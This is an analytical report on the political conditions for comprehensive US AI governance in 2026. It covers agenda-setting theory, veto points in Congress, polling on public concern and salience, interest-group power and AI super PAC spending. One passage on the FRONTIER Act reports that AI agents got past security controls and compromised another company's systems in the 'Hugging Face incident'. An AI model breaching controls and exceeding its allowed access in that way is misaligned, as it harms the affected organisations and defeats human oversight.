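# Political conditions for comprehensive AI governance: public concern, labour, incidents, state authority and insurance

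## What counts as comprehensive AI governance, and how an issue becomes law

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and private rules through which societies steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Most existing governance is partial. One rule covers hiring software, another applies in a single US state, and much of the rest consists of companies' promises about their own conduct. Comprehensive AI governance means binding rules that cover AI developers across sectors, enforced by a public body that can inspect developers, order changes and punish violations.

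Few places have such rules, and the United States has no broad federal AI law. Most US voters think the Trump administration and Congress do not take the risks of AI seriously enough, and they want new regulations, according to an October 2026 Reuters poll cited in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lack of public demand is therefore a poor explanation for the missing law. Something else has to turn that demand into law, and the usual candidates are a further rise in public concern, elections, organised labour, accidents, the government's authority over AI firms, and insurers. Judging any of them requires knowing what it is supposed to produce and at which stage of lawmaking it could act.

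### Four tests

AI rules count as comprehensive in this report if they meet four conditions. They are binding, so companies cannot opt out of them or rewrite them. They apply across sectors, including banking, health care and education. They cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, as well as the businesses that buy from them. And they are enforced by a body whose officials can inspect a company, order it to make changes, and penalise it if it refuses.

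A frontier developer might announce that it will test every new model for dangerous abilities and hold back any that fail. This promise applies whatever industry uses the model, but it isn't binding. The company wrote it, interprets it, and can revise it the week before a release that the old wording would have delayed. Consumer-protection law may apply to a firm that lies about its testing. This protection is useful, but it leaves the firm to decide whether its tests are adequate, and no one outside the firm can require better ones.

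California's Senate Bill 53, which passed in 2025, is a harder case. It is a disclosure law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report what goes wrong. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as do confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

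SB 53 is binding, covers frontier developers, and applies whatever industry uses the model. It falls short on enforcement. The Attorney General can seek a penalty after a breach, but the law creates no official who can keep a model off the market or order a developer to make it safer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls the design an answer to an "evidence dilemma": rules that come too early may entrench bad policy, and rules that come too late may leave people exposed. Companies therefore choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI. That may well be the right amount of law for now, but SB 53 would still not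 be comprehensive, because the four tests measure a law's reach and power rather than whether it is good policy.

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a regulator's permission before it may release a model or, in stricter versions, train one. Drug approval is the familiar example. Licensing is binding almost by definition, and the power to refuse a licence is a real one, but the regime's scope may still be too narrow. A licence for AI medical devices would not cover the general-purpose model they are built on or any use outside medicine. A licence for the few most powerful models would pass all four tests even if it did not cover an employer's small hiring tool, because "comprehensive" does not mean exhaustive. No federal law of this kind exists. The day after the November 2026 elections, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, forecast something close to it,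 a federal bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models.

### Four stages

Public worry, political attention, a statute and a working regulator are separate stages, and each can occur without the one after it.

Public concern is what people think and feel about AI. The agenda is the list of problems to which people in government are paying serious attention, a definition from the political scientist John Kingdon quoted in the textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting*. Enactment is the passage of a binding law. Lasting enforcement means that years later, a body with staff and money still inspects and punishes violations.

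Neighbouring stages can be far apart. In September 2026, AI was clearly on the congressional agenda, and members had introduced dozens of bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless measure" on electricity costs.

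A force that carries an issue through one stage of policymaking can fail at the next, largely because the people who matter change. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026), a research review for the Brookings Institution, describes a model by Howlett and colleagues in which participation is broad while an issue is reaching the agenda, narrows to those with formal authority when the decision is made, and broadens again during implementation. Millions of mildly worried people can make an issue impossible to ignore, but they are not in the room when committee members settle the wording of a bill. Most of them will have stopped following the issue by the time a regulator writes its guidance, while AI companies will still be following it.

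Not all public concern about AI reaches the political agenda. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that attention to AI on social media generally precedes attention in Congress. The effect appeared when the public discussed AI's economic side but disappeared when the public discussed its ethics, even though policymakers' own interest in AI ethics was growing. Signé suggests that officials may listen selectively for signals that match their existing priorities. Social media users are not the same population as the electorate, so the finding is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that public concern about every aspect of AI influences policymakers equally.

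A law can also be passed and have little or no effect. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, but in July 2026 the compliance site AI Law Tracker still listed its start date as 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 is in force, but much of its strength depends on later decisions by officials. Ziosi and colleagues point to decisions about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a company's safety framework has to be, and how the state sorts the incident reports it receives. If officials are lenient on each of these points, SB 53 could require little more than paperwork, even if its text is never amended.

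### Streams and windows

The best-known account of how issues move from one stage to another is Kingdon's, from 1984. He built it on the earlier "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and people looking for something to decide circulate within an organisation and meet partly by luck. In Kingdon's version, three streams run through government more or less independently.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they ought to fix. *Why Was the Policy Idea on the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel Gazetted in Kenya?*, which applies Kingdon's framework to Kenyan health policy, lists three ways this happens: indicators of how bad the condition is, focusing events such as a disaster, and feedback from existing programmes. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The proposals that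 survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups, party control and what Kingdon called the national mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political situation coincide. Someone usually has to connect them. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, who may be a legislator, lobbyist or academic. Policy entrepreneurs use their time and reputation to attach a favoured solution to whatever problem has just become urgent.

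In a small example from Congress in August 2026, a policy entrepreneur linked a new problem to an existing proposal. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, had already been written when OpenAI's AI agents got past security controls and compromised another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident. Representative Suhas Subramanyam then pressed for a committee session on the bill in September, with new language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. But by mid-September, consensus was elusive and President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

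Kingdon's original account was mainly about agendas and left a gap at the stage where the FRONTIER Act stalled. Later scholars tried to fill that gap. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues that has two windows. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a proposal to produce a bill. In the decision window, someone has to assemble the votes, so party numbers and veto powers start to matter. Øvald, in a 2024 revision of the model, argues that the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, and that much of the bargaining over content comes afterwards. If so, a politician who promises "AI legislation" after an accident has settled very little about what the law will contain.

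The framework can explain almost any outcome in hindsight, because one can say the window was open if a bill passed and closed if it failed. Cairney and Zahariadis responded to this problem in 2016 with testable propositions, such as that adoption is more likely when the governing party "owns" the issue and organised opposition is weak. It is also doubtful that the streams are independent, at least for AI. Khanal and colleagues, also in Signé's review, argue that large technology companies influence all three at once by promoting some problems over others, offering their own platforms as the solution, and paying for lobbying and research. The framework is still useful as a checklist. When someone claims that an event will bring regulation, one can ask which stream the event affects and what state the other two are in.

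### Veto points

A veto point is a place in the lawmaking process where someone can stop a proposal. The US Congress has many. A bill normally needs a House committee to take it up and a House majority to pass it. In the Senate, it needs a committee to take it up and, for most legislation, 60 of 100 senators to end debate. Both chambers have to agree on identical text. Then the president has to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber has to override the veto.

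As a rough calculation, if we count those as six points and a popular bill has an independent 80% chance at each, it becomes law about 26% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself six times), because it has to pass all of them. If a determined opponent controls one of the six and lets the bill through only 5% of the time, the chance falls below 2%. Even if everyone else were certain to agree, it would be only 5%.

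The independence assumption is too pessimistic in one respect, since a single election can move committee chairs and floor majorities together, though it cannot move all the points by the same amount. Hashim's early count gave the Democrats as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats from January 2027. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto with every member voting takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

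There are ways around a veto point. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could insert AI rules into the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. The president could then veto the AI rules only by rejecting everything else in the bill. Advocates can also pursue state laws instead of federal ones. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that the frontier AI law Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 was part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules.

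Veto points also protect a law once it has passed, because repeal has to clear the same obstacles. They protect enforcement much less, because an administration that cannot repeal a statute can often leave posts empty or decline to bring cases.

### Necessary, sufficient, contributing

Claims that some force "leads to" regulation can mean at least three different things. A necessary condition is one without which the law does not happen. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees the law whenever it is present. A contributing cause makes the law likelier, quicker or stronger, and may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Write *L* for the law and *X* for the force:

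- *X* is necessary if P(*L* | not *X*) = 0.
- *X* is sufficient if P(*L* | *X*) = 1.
- *X* contributes if, with other circumstances held the same, bringing about *X* raises the probability of *L*.

Each claim also needs different evidence. One law that passed without *X* refutes necessity, and one case of *X* with no law refutes sufficiency, at least over the period in question. The United States in 2026 has majority support but no law, which shows that majority support is not sufficient over that period. It does not show whether majority support is necessary or whether it helps. Contribution is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison between places or periods that are alike except for *X*. A list of famous laws that followed famous disasters does not provide that comparison, because it leaves out the disasters that no law followed.

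*Travelling Far and Wide*, an article that applies Kingdon's framework to autocracies, argues that all three of his streams must be ready before an agenda can change, and that even then it may not. Signé cites Birkland's finding that focusing events do not automatically open a policy window either, and that much depends on whether the causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

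A force may also have little effect alone but be decisive in combination with another. An accident may produce little more than hearings if no bill is ready, and even a finished bill may wait for years without an accident. Two forecasts from November 2026 differ on the role of a crisis. Mills thought that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Hashim did not rely on a crisis, and expected a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027 because of larger majorities, a weakened president and softer resistance from companies. If Hashim is right, an accident could help but is not necessary.

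### The position in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, all based on transparency and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, now pending in Congress, would require independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Great American AI Act, which would displace state laws on AI model development for three years, is still a discussion draft (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects their control of committees to shift the agenda. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce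 it. Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, can still veto legislation.

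## Public concern about AI: how widespread it is and how much it matters to people

Public concern is the first of the four stages towards a working AI regulator, and polls can measure it in three ways. Opinion is the side a person takes, such as favouring or opposing stricter rules for AI. Intensity is how strongly they hold that view. Salience is how much weight they give AI against other issues. A voter may favour safety tests for AI models, feel strongly about them, and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Most headlines about AI polls report opinion, but salience is more useful to a legislator wondering whether inaction will lose votes. In 2026, polls of opinion and salience gave very different results.

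### Opinion and intensity

Most Americans favour regulating AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The university polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

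The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on almost the same dates. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% chose "too slow". Among Republicans, 54% chose "too fast", compared with 76% of Democrats. The sample came from a probability-based panel, meaning researchers recruited its members at random instead of accepting volunteers.

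In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Those who wanted more included 61% of Republicans and 57% of people who said they love AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reported on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October, in which 76% of respondents and 73% of daily AI users said that government does too little to regulate AI.

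These pollsters used different samples and questions, so a quirk in one method can't explain the majority. The exact size of the majority varies with how the questions are worded.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, but only about half of them (38% of all adults) were "very" concerned. A larger share, 74% of adults, thought it "very important" for the country to establish guardrails for AI, so people seem to want rules more strongly than they fear AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that in a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 40% said it was "extremely" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was "very" urgent. Those numbers are high, but they don't show how voters would rank AI regulation against other problems, because someone can call many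 problems extremely urgent in the same interview.

### Salience

Navigator asks registered voters to choose, from a long list, the five issues that "are most important for the President and Congress to focus on". In December 2025, 7% picked AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that Navigator tested during the year.

Navigator Research's *Navigator Update* (2025) listed scores for 21 issues that December, ranging from 4% to 57% and averaging about 22%. AI therefore rose from near the bottom of the list to roughly the middle in ten months. In October it was level with crime and taxes, while the cost of living was at 61%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and health care at 41%.

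The 14-point rise between December and October is too large to be a sampling accident. With about 1,000 interviews in each wave, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 3 points. The changes from one wave to the next are less certain, because each is four or five points, only a little above its margin of error, and the weighting pollsters apply to their samples widens those margins.

Over the same period, people's opinions about AI changed much less than the importance they attached to the issue. Support for more regulation in Navigator's polls rose from 60% to 66%. The share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). In September 2026 it was 53%.

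It is harder to say why AI's score rose. It grew by about half a point a month between December and August and then by five points a month. The faster growth followed a run of security incidents, including the Hugging Face breach in July, but they may not have caused it. The August wave also came after that breach, and AI was still at only 11%. If the breach drove the change, it did so with a delay, perhaps because people took notice only after later incidents or weeks of news coverage.

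Other developments could also explain the rise in AI's salience. Claims Journal described rising electricity prices that people blamed on data centres, midterm candidates in both parties running against AI expansion, and a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most advanced models. These reached the public at around the same time, and Navigator's series has no comparison group that missed any of them. Because each poll used a separate sample, the series also can't show which people changed their priorities. A pollster could get closer to the cause by interviewing the same people before and after an incident, or by comparing people it happened to interview a few days before an incident with those it interviewed a few days after. The series does show that salience can triple within a year, but not whether the new level will outlast the election campaign.

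AI also looks less important in polls with stricter question formats. When respondents can choose five issues, an issue can score well without being anybody's first choice. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that people said they cared about. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed, sponsored the poll and had reason to hope AI would rank higher. Just before the midterms, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (YouGov, 2026) found inflation at a record level of importance in early October.

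An open-ended question is an even harder test of how much an issue matters to people. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked people to name up to five government priorities in their own words. About 7 in 10 mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025).

Senior congressional staff had a similar impression of voters. In an April survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them listed inflation among the three issues they expected to matter most to Americans in the midterms, and 6% listed AI or data centres. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI is important but isn't, and shouldn't be, most Americans' main concern.

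### Which worries lead

When pollsters ask about AI worries one at a time, majorities share nearly all of them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. In the same poll, 62% feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, 商傳媒 reported.

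Questions that make people choose between concerns give a clearer ranking. When Navigator asked respondents for their two biggest worries about AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% chose economic harm, including job losses, and 35% chose harm to society, which covered fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to learn. The safety category combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity. Quinnipiac separated the two kinds of danger. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. These results suggest that people worry more about misuse than loss of control, while jobs rank first or second depending on the question.

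The order of these worries matters because people with different worries want different laws. Those who fear scams may be content with heavier sentences for scammers, while those who fear for their jobs may want retraining or limits on layoffs. Claims Journal reported that 72% of Americans would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March, and a county planning board can satisfy them without regulating AI models. Only some of these worries lead directly to rules for frontier developers, so the 66% who want "more regulation" want several different things. Schiff's finding about Congress and social media was that economic concern reached lawmakers and ethical concern did not. If that still holds, concern about jobs may reach them more easily than concern about the dangers that frontier rules address.

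### How wording changes the answer

Some survey respondents agree with almost any statement read to them, a tendency known as acquiescence or agreement bias. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives an example from 2023: 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when the item was about supporting it, and 37% opposed it when the item was about opposing it, which adds up to more than 100%. The survey had a nationally representative sample of 1,099 Americans, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025).

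The two figures add up to 108% because agreement bias inflates them. If everyone had held a settled view, opposition could not have exceeded 29%. If the 37% is more accurate, support was at most 63%, which is still a majority. Agreement bias does not explain that majority, since a question with balanced options and no statement to agree with gives about the same result. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much".

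Questions that mention no trade-off are a bigger problem. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, allows a rough comparison because the same 2,000 adults answered both kinds of question. When no trade-off was mentioned, 76% said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. When asked to choose between more oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress, 54% chose oversight, 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. The questions also differ in other ways, so the 22-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning a trade-off. Part of the drop came from people who were unsure, and among those who chose, 70% preferred oversight and 30% preferred speed.

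Even the tradeoff in that question may be a weak test of how much people would give up, because the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast would see slower AI as another benefit. Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for independent standards has the same weakness.

Some pollsters have asked about a more serious sacrifice, losing the US lead in AI to China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping that lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority preferred the rules even if the country might lose its lead. A year earlier, the firm had found that most voters wanted to keep the lead, so they were choosing between two things they valued. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found a wider margin, with about 8 in 10 voters favouring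 careful development and 2 in 10 favouring rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But a national lead is remote from people's daily lives, and asking them to accept a higher household bill or a delayed medical treatment would be a tougher test of how much they would give up for regulation.

Support for pausing AI also depends on which answers a poll offers. In October 2025, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI development until developers prove it safe, according to Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down, even though public alarm had if anything grown in between.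 Apparently, many people who back a pause when it is the only restriction offered prefer a milder one when it is available.

The Future of Life Institute, Demand Progress and Navigator all have political aims, and a poll's sponsor picks the questions and decides which answers to publish. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covered another such poll, commissioned by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers. The majority for regulation doesn't depend on its advocates' polls, because a pollster with different loyalties found it too. Fox News, which employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, found in May that 80% of voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation in AI regulation, while 19% chose innovation.

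Public knowledge of AI is limited. When Program for Public Consultation (2025) described a set of concerns about AI to respondents, 28% had heard a lot about them and 35% had heard little or nothing, rising to half among independents. In Quinnipiac University (2025), 54% said they didn't know enough to judge whether the people developing AI represent their interests. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and people have probably learned more since.

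In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to want it regulated, so ignorance doesn't seem to produce the support. But limited knowledge may make opinion easier to shift. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an online experiment with 2,142 Americans in which some read about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Experiments like this measure answers given soon after one message, and in real campaigns opponents reply. Still, AI companies with large advertising budgets could use the effect.

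Lundgren and Tallberg's own experiment comes closest to the choices that lawmakers face. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked them to pick one from each pair. Each proposal had a randomly assigned objective (safety or innovation), regulator (government or the technology firms) and level (national or international). Because the features were assigned at random, the researchers can use this design, called a conjoint experiment, to isolate how much each one contributes to a proposal's success.

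People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Since the average proposal wins half the time, safety-first proposals won about 56% of their contests and innovation-first proposals about 44%. This gap is much smaller than 80% to 19%, partly because pairs in which both proposals have the same objective pull the averages towards 50%. The rest of the difference suggests that people do prefer safety but also give considerable weight to other things. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Legislators and senior officials come largely from that group, so they may care somewhat less about safety than the people who want AI laws.

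### Whom people trust to regulate

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the companies' leaders, 29% had not much, and 24% had at least some. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres.

People trust government only a little more than they trust companies. On the same question, 59% did not trust the national government at all. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Distrust of companies creates demand for a regulator, but many people would doubt that regulator because they also distrust the government.

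Many people would prefer AI to be regulated by someone outside both government and the AI industry. When Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts from outside both. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is far higher than the 33% in Navigator's poll, but the Harvard CAPS/Harris respondents weren't choosing between an agency and independent experts, and the word "bipartisan" may have reassured people who dislike whichever party is in power.

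Independent experts, the public's preferred regulator, would not meet the enforcement requirement for comprehensive AI governance without a government body behind them. A law could have outside experts carry out the tests and an agency act on the results. Polling suggests that voters would accept this arrangement more readily than an ordinary federal department, though people who support "independent experts" may not have considered who would enforce the experts' advice.

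### Other countries

Support for regulating AI extends beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was above the midpoint of the scale in all seven countries. It was highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in India and South Africa.

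The countries differ more over the purpose of regulation. Britons, Germans and Americans had the strongest preference for safety over innovation. The preference was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, but had one of the weakest preferences for safety. Chinese and British respondents who agree that AI needs rules may therefore want quite different ones.

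Public opinion on who should regulate AI also varies by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government regulation to self-regulation by technology firms. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private rules where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology. International regulation was more popular than national regulation in five of the seven countries. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the US, where they had no clear preference.

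British, German and American respondents wanted much the same things, yet Germany is subject to the European Union's AI Act and the United States has no federal counterpart. The importance people attach to AI is unlikely to explain this difference in law. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), people in 107 countries and areas most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's most pressing problem.

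## Why majority support does not become law by itself

The difference between German and American AI law is puzzling only if public opinion normally turns into law. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) makes roughly that case: as problems with a new technology pile up, the public calls for intervention, policymakers typically respond with new rules, and politicians who dismiss the concern risk their credibility. As a chain of premises, the argument runs:

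1. Most people want AI regulated.
2. Politicians know this.
3. Politicians who ignore it lose votes.
4. Politicians who stand to lose votes over an issue will legislate on it, and can.

If all four hold, politicians will regulate AI. The first is true, although "regulation" covers many different laws.

The second was mostly true by the autumn of 2026. More than 700 candidates ran digital ads about data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*). But a politician can know that voters dislike data centres without knowing what they think about safety testing. Politicians also misjudge their voters. Broockman and Skovron found in 2018 that US state politicians thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they actually were. In 2019, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found similar errors among senior congressional staff,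 which were worse among those who relied more on business and conservative groups. An aide who hears about AI mainly from AI companies could easily underestimate the demand for rules.

The third premise requires more of voters, who must know where the candidates stand, see a difference between them, and care enough to switch their vote. The fourth leaves out the veto points in Congress, where a bill can fail even when a majority is willing to pass it, and the organised opposition that the bill meets on the way.

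### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict that opposition in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples here are not his.

| | A few benefit | Many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: publishers against AI firms over copyright | Entrepreneurial politics: safety rules for frontier developers |
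| **Many pay** | Client politics: tax breaks for data centres | Majoritarian politics: tax-funded retraining open to everyone |

Rules for frontier developers impose costs on a few companies and benefit everyone. Suppose a rule costs five developers $100 million a year each, and reduces risk by an amount worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults. Its benefits total $2.6 billion a year and its costs $500 million. But each developer has reason to spend up to $100 million a year fighting it, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon supporting it for a $10 benefit.

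Wilson thought such rules could pass. He credited policy entrepreneurs, such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, with rousing an unorganised public behind the strong car-safety and clean-air laws that the United States passed in the 1960s and 1970s. AI fits Wilson's grid imperfectly because AI companies disagree about safeguards. Anthropic has funded efforts to strengthen them, while OpenAI's president has funded the other side, which makes the dispute somewhat closer to interest-group politics.

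In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues tracked 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the richer side did not reliably win. On most of the issues, policy stayed the same, which suits a company that wants no new law.

### Quiet politics

Wilson's grid leaves out how much attention the public pays to an issue. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) focuses on this, comparing fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid little attention. They had lobbyists and technical knowledge, legislators deferred to them, and governments often left the details to working groups full of business people. On executive pay, where the public was angry, politicians had more reason to oppose managers.

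If Culpepper is right, the rise in AI's salience during 2026 should have weakened the companies. It probably did, but unevenly. Voters talk about electricity bills and jobs, not about how much computing power should make a company a "frontier developer" or what counts as a reportable incident. Those definitions determine how much a law requires, so companies could lose the public argument over whether to have a law and still get its requirements weakened considerably during drafting.

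Hall and Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly subsidize legislators who already agree with them, by providing research, draft text and political intelligence. A congressional office with two people covering technology may accept that help without anyone changing their mind. Firms also have structural power even when they don't lobby, because governments want their investment.

### Whose opinions count

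Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested the link between opinion and law in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They then used a single regression to estimate how each of the three measures related to policy change after accounting for the other two.

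On its own, median opinion predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included affluent citizens (0.76) and interest groups (0.56), the coefficient for median opinion fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards the status quo. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

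The published criticisms are serious. Middle-income and affluent opinion correlated at about 0.78, so the regression had to separate them using the limited number of questions on which they diverged. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the method could miss real influence by average citizens under those conditions, and noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) counted majorities in the same data. Middle-income and rich Americans were on opposite sides of only 185 questions, and on those the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

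Peter Enns (2015) added that when middle-income and affluent Americans want the same thing, middle-income people get what they want even if policymakers ignore their views. Gilens and Page don't dispute this, but they regard it as democracy by coincidence, which lasts only as long as the two groups agree.

Disagreement about AI between income groups appears fairly small. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes also prefer safety, but less strongly. A clash between rich and middle-income opinion is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a federal law. Interest groups and the bias towards the status quo explain it better, and Branham and colleagues' recount does not overturn the findings on either.

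### What AI money bought in 2026

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on US elections for the first time in the 2026 midterms, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started with around $100 million, including $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

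*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is a lot for one industry, but only about 1% of the $7 billion in political advertising that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted by late October (*Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026).

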